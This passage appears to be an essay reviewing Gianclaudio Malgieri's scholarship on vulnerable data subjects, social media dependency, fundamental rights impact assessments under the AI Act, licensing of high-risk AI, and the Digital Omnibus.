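In *The vulnerable data subject*, Malgieri and González Fuster (2022) examine whether being a woman is enough to make someone a vulnerable data subject. They suspect that the law's average data subject was originally male. The 1995 data protection directive used male pronouns throughout. The GDPR uses "he or she" but leaves gender out of its list of specially protected data.

Some regulators do connect gender with vulnerability. In 2020 the Spanish authority gave women and children as examples of "more vulnerable" groups. Malgieri and González Fuster also cite the Polish authority, but that evidence is weaker because its list of high-risk processing includes grading people by age or gender to decide what to offer them, which could disadvantage men as well.

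A 2016 study for the European Commission found that women had more trouble than men comparing energy, online and financial deals. Men were slightly more likely to do nothing when they had a problem, and to overpay because they couldn't use certain payment methods. Treating vulnerability as layered fits these results better than treating it as a label, because the same person can be at a disadvantage in one market and not in another.

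### Objections to the book

Winau and Faisal both recommend the book, but they doubt that a controller could apply its theory without knowing where the thresholds lie. Winau thinks it is unclear how much each layer of vulnerability raises the risk, and how much protection would make the risk acceptable. Faisal asks when an imbalance of power becomes intolerable. The warehouse worker has three layers, and her employer cannot tell from the theory whether two would have been enough. Malgieri has since worked on methods for grading severity, which may partly solve this problem.

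Winau also asks whether safeguards must cover people who are not vulnerable. Malgieri's own reply in the eighth chapter suggests that they often must. If a company should not investigate which customers are vulnerable, it can protect them only by protecting all its customers. Doing so costs the company little if the safeguard is plain language, but a lot if it has to end personalised advertising.

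Her related question, about layers that need different safeguards, is harder to answer. A bank customer with dementia may need a relative to have access to her account, while a customer whose partner controls her money needs the bank to deny him access. The bank has to learn something about each customer before it can help her, which is close to the individual assessment that Malgieri wants to avoid.

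Faisal argues that children may belong in a third category, beside average and vulnerable adults, because they stay in unequal relationships for many years and already have their own rules in the GDPR, and says Malgieri does not discuss this. Luna's theory suggests an answer, since it would treat youth as a layer of vulnerability that gradually wears off. The GDPR's rule on children's consent to online services instead uses a fixed age, between 13 and 16 depending on the country. A fixed age is crude, but a website can apply it much more easily than it can judge a teenager's maturity.

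In the eighth chapter, Malgieri also recommends that legislators define vulnerability in general terms, and that regularly updated guidelines list its sources and suitable safeguards. Winau regrets that Malgieri does not propose any wording. A proposed text would have helped, because the European Commission showed no obvious interest in writing one.

At the Brussels Privacy Symposium in November 2022, Commission official Joanna Szumanska said that the EU had no harmonised definition of vulnerability and that member states were better placed to provide one. According to *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2022* (Barros Vale, Demetzou and colleagues, 2023), her own tentative definition tied vulnerability to belonging to "a certain group", an approach Malgieri wants the law to abandon.

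At the same event, the Brussels Privacy Hub and the Future of Privacy Forum launched VULNERA, an observatory on vulnerable people in data protection, which Malgieri introduced. Quirine Eijkman of the Dutch human rights institute spoke about the Netherlands' childcare benefits scandal. A government fraud-detection system had given higher risk scores to people with dual nationality, yet her institute received no complaints about it. Her account supports Malgieri's preference for duties on controllers, because people in a weak position often do not use their rights.

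### Vulnerability in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, a binding provision, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the law firm Holla's guide *The AI Act explained* (2025).

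The draft ban discussed at the 2022 symposium covered only age and physical or mental disability. The final version is broader but still resembles a list of groups, and it probably would not cover the self-defence advertisements. Having suffered violence is not a matter of age or, by itself, a disability, and it fits poorly under "social or economic situation". The women would also have to show significant harm. The GDPR's fairness principle has no such conditions, so the older law may protect them better in this case.

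Vulnerability has other meanings elsewhere in the Act. According to *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act* (2024), the Act mostly treats it as a trait or state of certain people and sometimes as a relation, but does not recognize that all interactions between humans and AI involve vulnerability, in degrees that depend on design. That idea is close to Luna's view that vulnerability is universal but varies in degree.

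In *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act* (2025), Maria-Lucia Rebrean, a doctoral researcher at Leiden, and Malgieri propose an interpretation of the concept for the Act. In their later work they treat vulnerability as arising from situations and relationships, and they probably do so here too. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit they wrote with five co-authors for assessing large online platforms. Assessors using it ask how a particular part of a platform might make people vulnerable, rather than starting from a fixed list of groups. One example is the risk to LGBTQ+ politicians during an election campaign.

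If courts read Article 5 in this way, a "specific social or economic situation" could include a temporary one, such as a sudden job loss, but it would be less clear what the Act bans. An article on the website Transformative Private Law uses the Act as an example of how vulnerability has become a broad, loosely defined term that gives courts and regulators little guidance. Malgieri's two conditions, a significant imbalance and a higher risk, would narrow the term somewhat, but companies would still need to know how large the imbalance must be.

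### Dependency on social media

Malgieri has also helped study vulnerability through surveys. According to Leiden University's *NWA Project on Vulnerability and Social Media awarded to Gianclaudio Malgieri* (2024), the Dutch Research Council gave €863,000 to RESOCIAL, a project he leads on the vulnerabilities and resilience of social media users. The project started in June 2024 and brings together legal scholars and computer scientists.

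*Mapping Social Media Dependency* (Schokkenbroek, Rebrean and colleagues, 2026), part of RESOCIAL, surveyed 873 adult social media users in 21 EU countries. Malgieri and his six co-authors published the results at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They measured two kinds of dependency, each on a scale from 1 to 5. *Functional* dependency means relying on platforms to meet needs such as staying in touch or running a business. *Psychological* dependency means compulsive use and a loss of control. They then used a statistical method to group people with similar scores into five profiles.

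| Profile | Share of users | Average age | Functional score | Psychological score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-dependency pragmatic use | 14.3% | 39.7 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Functional use | 32.1% | 35.5 | 2.70 | 1.68 |
| Moderate-dependency hedonic use | 31.8% | 33.2 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| High-dependency social use | 16.4% | 31.4 | 2.90 | 3.27 |
| Very high-dependency multi-motivated use | 5.4% | 30.2 | 3.05 | 4.21 |

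More dependent users tended to be younger and less satisfied with their health, social lives and general situation. People who mainly used TikTok had the highest average scores for both kinds of dependency. Schokkenbroek and colleagues conclude that dependency is layered and shaped by circumstances.

The results fit the idea that vulnerability comes in degrees. They are weaker evidence that it has distinct layers, because the profiles look much like steps on a single scale. Psychological dependency rises steadily from one profile to the next, while functional dependency barely changes after the first. The survey measured dependency, not the harm it might cause, and it left out children, the only group the GDPR names as vulnerable.

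The researchers also tested whether manipulative design was linked to dependency. They showed each participant two of thirteen features that prolong use, such as endless scrolling, and asked how often they encountered them. People who reported more exposure were slightly more dependent, with correlations of about 0.09 for functional and 0.11 for psychological dependency. But exposure did not significantly predict which profile someone belonged to once the researchers controlled for age, motives and other factors.

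This is some evidence against the view that platforms create vulnerability through their design, but the test was not strong. Two features out of thirteen give only a rough measure of exposure, and most users of large platforms probably encounter many of these features. A survey taken at a single point in time also cannot separate cause from effect, since dependent users spend more time where these features appear.

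Malgieri leads VaROS, a larger programme that combines RESOCIAL's findings with those of three other projects, which studied digital care and housing for older adults, young people's lives online and offline, and digital help for neurodiverse young people. According to Leiden University's *Digital vulnerability exposed* (2026), VaROS has a budget of €1.4 million for two years from August 2026. The researchers plan to produce a common framework and practical guidance for Dutch and European policymakers. "Resilience should not mean telling citizens to simply adapt to technology," Malgieri said. He wants governments and platforms to take more of the responsibility.

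## Assessing and justifying AI before it is used

People usually receive an explanation after a system has made a decision about them, when the damage may already be hard to repair. Malgieri's third main idea is that organisations should examine risky AI and show that it is acceptable before they use or sell it. The AI Act requires some organisations to do part of this through the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in Article 27.

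### What Article 27 requires

The duty covers public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services such as education or housing, when they deploy any system on the Act's list of high-risk uses except those for critical infrastructure, such as the water supply. It also covers anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. So a bank that scores loan applicants needs a FRIA, but an ordinary private company that screens job applicants does not, even though its system is also high-risk.

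Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The private employer may still need a DPIA, which is not limited to certain kinds of organisation. A FRIA, unlike a DPIA, can cover systems that use no personal data. The DPIA is more demanding in one respect, because it includes a test of necessity and proportionality. Article 27 does not require this test, so a deployer could complete a FRIA without asking whether it needs the system. Where both duties apply, the FRIA supplements the DPIA.

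Malgieri campaigned for the FRIA before it became law. The Commission's 2021 draft did not include the assessment, but in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring it of nearly all deployers of high-risk systems. That September, during the final negotiations, the Brussels Privacy Hub published an appeal by more than a hundred academics to keep the assessment mandatory. Malgieri, then the Hub's co-director, helped organise the appeal.

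The appeal asked for clear criteria for judging impacts, public summaries of the results, participation by affected people and a role for independent authorities. The academics got only part of this. Article 27 lists what an assessment must describe but gives no criteria for judging how serious an impact is. Public authorities generally have to publish a summary in an EU database, but banks and insurers do not. Deployers must send their results to a supervisory authority but do not need its approval. Kaminski and Malgieri point out in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (2025) that deployers may consult affected groups but do not have to.

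### Judging how severe an impact is

Malgieri and Cristiana Santos of Utrecht University have since tried to supply the missing criteria. In *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, Malgieri and Santos (2025) criticise existing methods for defining severity through near-synonyms such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude", which are little help to someone filling in an assessment.

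They first distinguish violating a right from interfering with it. A court either finds a violation or does not, but an interference can be slight or serious. Staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with her private life. Filming her there is more serious, filming her through her living-room window is worse, and filming her in the toilet is worse still.

An assessor looks at three things to place an interference on this scale. The first is the breach of legal rules the system might cause: how seriously the law treats it, whether anyone can reverse it, how long it lasts, how widely it extends and whether it breaks several laws at once. The second is how society, the affected group and the affected individuals perceive the breach. The third is its practical effect on people's lives, including lost money and time, the number of people affected, their well-being and whether they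 can recover. The assessor rates each criterion low, medium or high.

Suppose a city wants to use a system that flags benefit claims as possible fraud. It expects to flag 2,000 claims a year and to stop payments for about eight weeks while staff investigate. In tests, the system wrongly flags claimants from ethnic minorities twice as often as others. The city might rate the impact like this:

| Type | Criterion | What the city would consider | Rating |
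|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Seriousness in law | Discrimination by an authority that claimants depend on | High |
| Legal | Reversibility | The city can compensate for discrimination but cannot undo it | High |
| Legal | Duration and scope | Eight weeks per case, in one city | Medium |
| Legal | Several breaches | Possible breaches of equality law and the GDPR | High |
| Perceived | Society, group and individuals | Minority claimants feel that the city treats them as suspects | High |
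| Practical | Money and time | Two months without benefits, and hours spent on appeals | High |
| Practical | Scale | 2,000 claimants a year, plus their families | Medium |
| Practical | Reversibility | The city can repay the money but may not be able to reverse an eviction | High |
| Practical | Well-being | Stress, debt and strained relationships | Medium |

The table is most useful for choosing remedies. If the city kept paying people during investigations, most of the practical ratings would fall, but the legal ratings for discrimination would stay high because the system would still single out minority claimants for investigation. The city would still have to fix or abandon the system.

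Malgieri and Santos do not measure likelihood, because they think existing methods already handle it better than they handle severity. They also leave out whether the organisation acted intentionally, which they think should affect the fine but not the severity of what happened to the victim.

### Can anyone grade a right?

Critics doubt that risks to rights can be measured the way a safety engineer measures brake failures, by how often they happen and how badly people get hurt. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, for instance, stresses that a court can find a violation without any proof of harm. If assessors look only for measurable harm, they will tend to notice lost income and injuries and miss damage to privacy or free expression. Grading could also encourage organisations to treat a "medium" interference with a right as acceptable.

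Malgieri and Santos accept much of this, so they begin with legal rules and treat damage as only one part of severity. Their main reply is that courts already grade interferences by seriousness. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about storing people's phone and internet records, the EU Court of Justice said that judges must measure "the seriousness of the interference" to decide whether a restriction is justified. Judges could not apply a proportionality test without some idea of how serious an interference is.

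This is a good answer to the claim that grading is impossible in principle, but a weaker defence of FRIAs, because a deployer grades its own system, whereas a judge hears both sides. The method also starts from a possible breach of existing rules, so it may underrate new harms that legislators have not addressed. Asking how people perceive the system helps only if they know about it.

Some methods go further and use numbers. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* presents FRIAct, which scores each right in the EU Charter. In an example published by MediaLaws (2025) for a system called LoanLens, the impact on human dignity gets 10 for intensity and 2 for the effort needed to repair it. These average to a severity of 6, and with the lowest probability score, the final figure is 6%. Freedom to conduct a business also gets 6%.

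Those figures look more precise than they are, because someone had to choose the 10 and the 2. Averaging them can also make a very intense harm look moderate because it is easy to repair. Malgieri and Santos avoid this by not reducing their ratings to a formula. The drawback is that two careful officials could give the benefits system different overall ratings, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Their method also does not settle how much risk is too much, a question that reviewers of Malgieri's book raised.

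In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues also think the AI Act lacks a clear method, and they propose assessing specific scenarios instead of broad categories of AI. The two approaches could work together, since the ratings in the table depend heavily on details such as when the city stops payments.

### Giving affected people a part

An official who rates how minority claimants perceive the system will probably guess badly unless she asks them. Kaminski and Malgieri argue that people affected by AI should help govern it, partly because AI often harms groups as well as individuals. Someone who sends her DNA to a company, for example, also reveals information about her relatives. There is also a democratic argument, since opaque systems increasingly influence how institutions treat people who had no say in them.

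Some of the most developed examples come from American cities. Oakland's privacy commission grew out of protests against a planned surveillance network that would have put cameras in schools and public housing. At least six of the commission's nine members must live in the city. In Seattle, city departments need the council's approval to acquire surveillance technology, and a working group assesses how each request would affect privacy and civil liberties. At least five of the group's seven members must represent organisations that work for equality or protect heavily monitored communities.

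EU law gives affected people less of a say. Official guidance suggests that a survey may satisfy the GDPR's qualified duty to consult people during a DPIA. The AI Act creates an advisory forum with members from industry, universities and civil society. But the Commission must choose members with recognised expertise in AI, which may exclude people who know a system only because it cut off their benefits.

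Participation can easily become a formality. Many American boards can only give advice and have little money. Kaminski and Malgieri also describe an awkward alliance between campaigners who want communities to be able to refuse a technology and organisations that consult people to manage risk. Both groups support participation, but a company managing its risks has usually already decided to use the technology.

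A serious consultation would take place before the city in the example bought the system. Claimants' organisations would receive the error rates for different groups and money to hire a statistician, and the city would have to answer their objections. If the city instead surveyed claimants on whether they support action against benefit fraud, most would say yes, and the city would learn nothing about its system.

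Kaminski and Malgieri want firmer legal duties and more support of this kind. Kaminski similarly concludes in *Voices In, Voices Out* that none of the laws she examined does enough to give affected people the information and expertise they need. The two scholars also propose letting groups contest an AI system collectively, which could change its design or end its use. This is probably their most important proposal, because a group with that right would not depend on the city's goodwill. Legislators would still have to decide who can speak for a group. San Francisco's police advisory boards represent districts and Phoenix's represent demographic groups, but neither arrangement guarantees that members share the views of the people they represent.

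### A licence for high-risk AI

Even after a good consultation, the city would normally decide whether to use the system. Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, would have a public authority decide first. Their paper *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes making it unlawful to sell a high-risk system until its developer has justified it and obtained a licence. Their working paper *From Transparency to Justification* (2022) had already suggested presuming such systems unlawful.

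They argue that enforcement after the fact comes too late and deters too little. Large companies can treat fines as a business expense, while regulators, who have far fewer resources, struggle to investigate opaque systems. Even a successful intervention can hurt people. When the Italian data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, some users who had become attached to it were distressed. The regulator had to choose between leaving a harmful product in use and taking it away from people who depended on it.

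They also address the concern that consent and explanation leave too much work to individuals. An explanation describes how a decision came about, whereas a justification shows that it meets a standard. The developer of a complex model, like the hospital system in Malgieri's 2021 study, may be unable to say exactly why the model reached a result but still be able to justify it by showing that the model is accurate, does not discriminate and uses only relevant data.

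The developer would have to prove that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Malgieri and Pasquale take more detailed tests from the data protection principles in Article 5 of the GDPR. For example, the supplier of the benefits system would have to show that it needs each type of data and did not simply adapt an algorithm built for another purpose. It would also publish its justification, or at least a summary, so that claimants could use it to challenge decisions.

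A licence could allow one use and forbid another. Researchers found that people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease had distinctive tremors in their mouse movements. A health service might get a licence to use this discovery for early diagnosis, while an employer that wanted to avoid hiring people at risk would not.

Malgieri and Pasquale go too far when they infer from Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which makes controllers responsible for demonstrating compliance, that automated decisions are illegal by default until the controller justifies them. A duty to prove compliance when asked is much weaker than a duty to get permission first, and they acknowledge that the GDPR does not generally require prior authorisation. Older Italian and French laws did require it for some sensitive processing, which shows that such a system is possible. But the EU then dropped the general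 duty to notify regulators, which, according to Recital 89 of the GDPR, was costly and did not always improve protection.

They call the draft AI Act a "timid" step towards licensing. It required a conformity assessment before a high-risk system went on sale, but they thought it covered too few systems, had too little on fairness and kept the documents confidential. The enacted Act also falls short of licensing, because providers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most systems on the high-risk list, including those that assess benefit claims.

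### Cost, capacity and innovation

Licensing could be expensive, and large companies can afford lawyers and tests more easily than start-ups can. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people, and with the most troubling uses. But they point out that a small company can also build a dangerous system, such as one that scores students, so they would adjust the requirements for small firms rather than exempt them. These proposals conflict, because a threshold high enough to protect start-ups would leave some dangerous systems unlicensed, and lowering it would make start-ups bear the expense again.

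The burden also depends on how many systems need a licence. The title and most of the article concern high-risk AI, but in places the authors extend the proposal to every AI system. A regulator could plausibly examine a few hundred systems for policing, credit and welfare, but not every chatbot and spam filter.

Malgieri and Pasquale propose charging applicants fees to pay for regulators' staff, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for new medicines. However, a regulator funded this way may come to depend on the companies it supervises. They admit that existing institutions would need investment and time to adapt. They would also require audits and licence renewals, because a company could obtain a licence and then stop following its conditions. Frequent updates to AI models would make renewal harder than it is for driving licences.

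Critics may also say that licensing delays useful products. The authors reply that it would direct innovation towards socially useful purposes and give developers more predictable rules. They cite credit scoring, where American law has long prevented lenders from using characteristics such as race or religion. This precedent shows that an industry can operate under strict limits, but not that licensing works, because a ban on certain data does not require advance approval of each scoring system. The case for licensing is strongest where mistakes are hard to reverse and few systems need review.

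### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission moved in the other direction by proposing the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the AI Act and several other digital laws. The Commission wants simpler, more consistent rules and estimated that its plans for digital regulation could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It also argued that companies could not fairly be expected to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules before the technical standards were ready.

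Malgieri criticised the package in interviews with EUobserver and Al Jazeera, which Universiteit Leiden summarises in *The Digital Omnibus is a risk for our digital rights*. He objected especially to the new definition of personal data. Under the proposal, if a hospital replaced patients' names with codes, kept the key and sent the records to an analytics company, the records would be personal data for the hospital. They might not be personal data for the company if it had no realistic way of identifying the patients, and it would then have no GDPR duties for them. Malgieri warned that protection would depend on "what a controller claims to know", although modern techniques can often re-identify people.

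The Commission presented the change as a clarification of existing case law. In September 2025, the Court of Justice had held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who receives them, so Malgieri's objection is partly to the Court's approach. But he has a point about enforcement. The legal test is whether a company can reasonably identify people, regardless of what it claims, and a regulator may find that difficult to check from outside.

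Malgieri was most worried about a provision that would treat developing and operating AI as a legitimate interest under the GDPR. He feared this would tilt the usual weighing of interests towards companies in advance and make it easier to collect personal data from the internet for training. He also criticised wider permission for automated decisions in contracts, which could reduce human oversight in banking and insurance.

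Other changes would introduce EU-wide lists to determine which processing needs a DPIA. Malgieri accepted that this could make practice more consistent, but thought DPIAs might turn into box-ticking and the lists might fall behind new technology. Providers that decided their system was not really high-risk would no longer have to record it in the EU database, so journalists and affected communities would find it harder to check that decision. But he welcomed closer cooperation between the authorities that protect fundamental rights and those that supervise products.

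The Omnibus also affects when the FRIA duty begins. The AI Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay until standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to fix the date for those systems at 2 December 2027, so the FRIA duty very likely starts then. The agreement did not cover the GDPR changes, including the new definition of personal data, which are in a separate proposal. Until the FRIA duty begins, the city could introduce its benefits system without a FRIA, but it would still need a DPIA.
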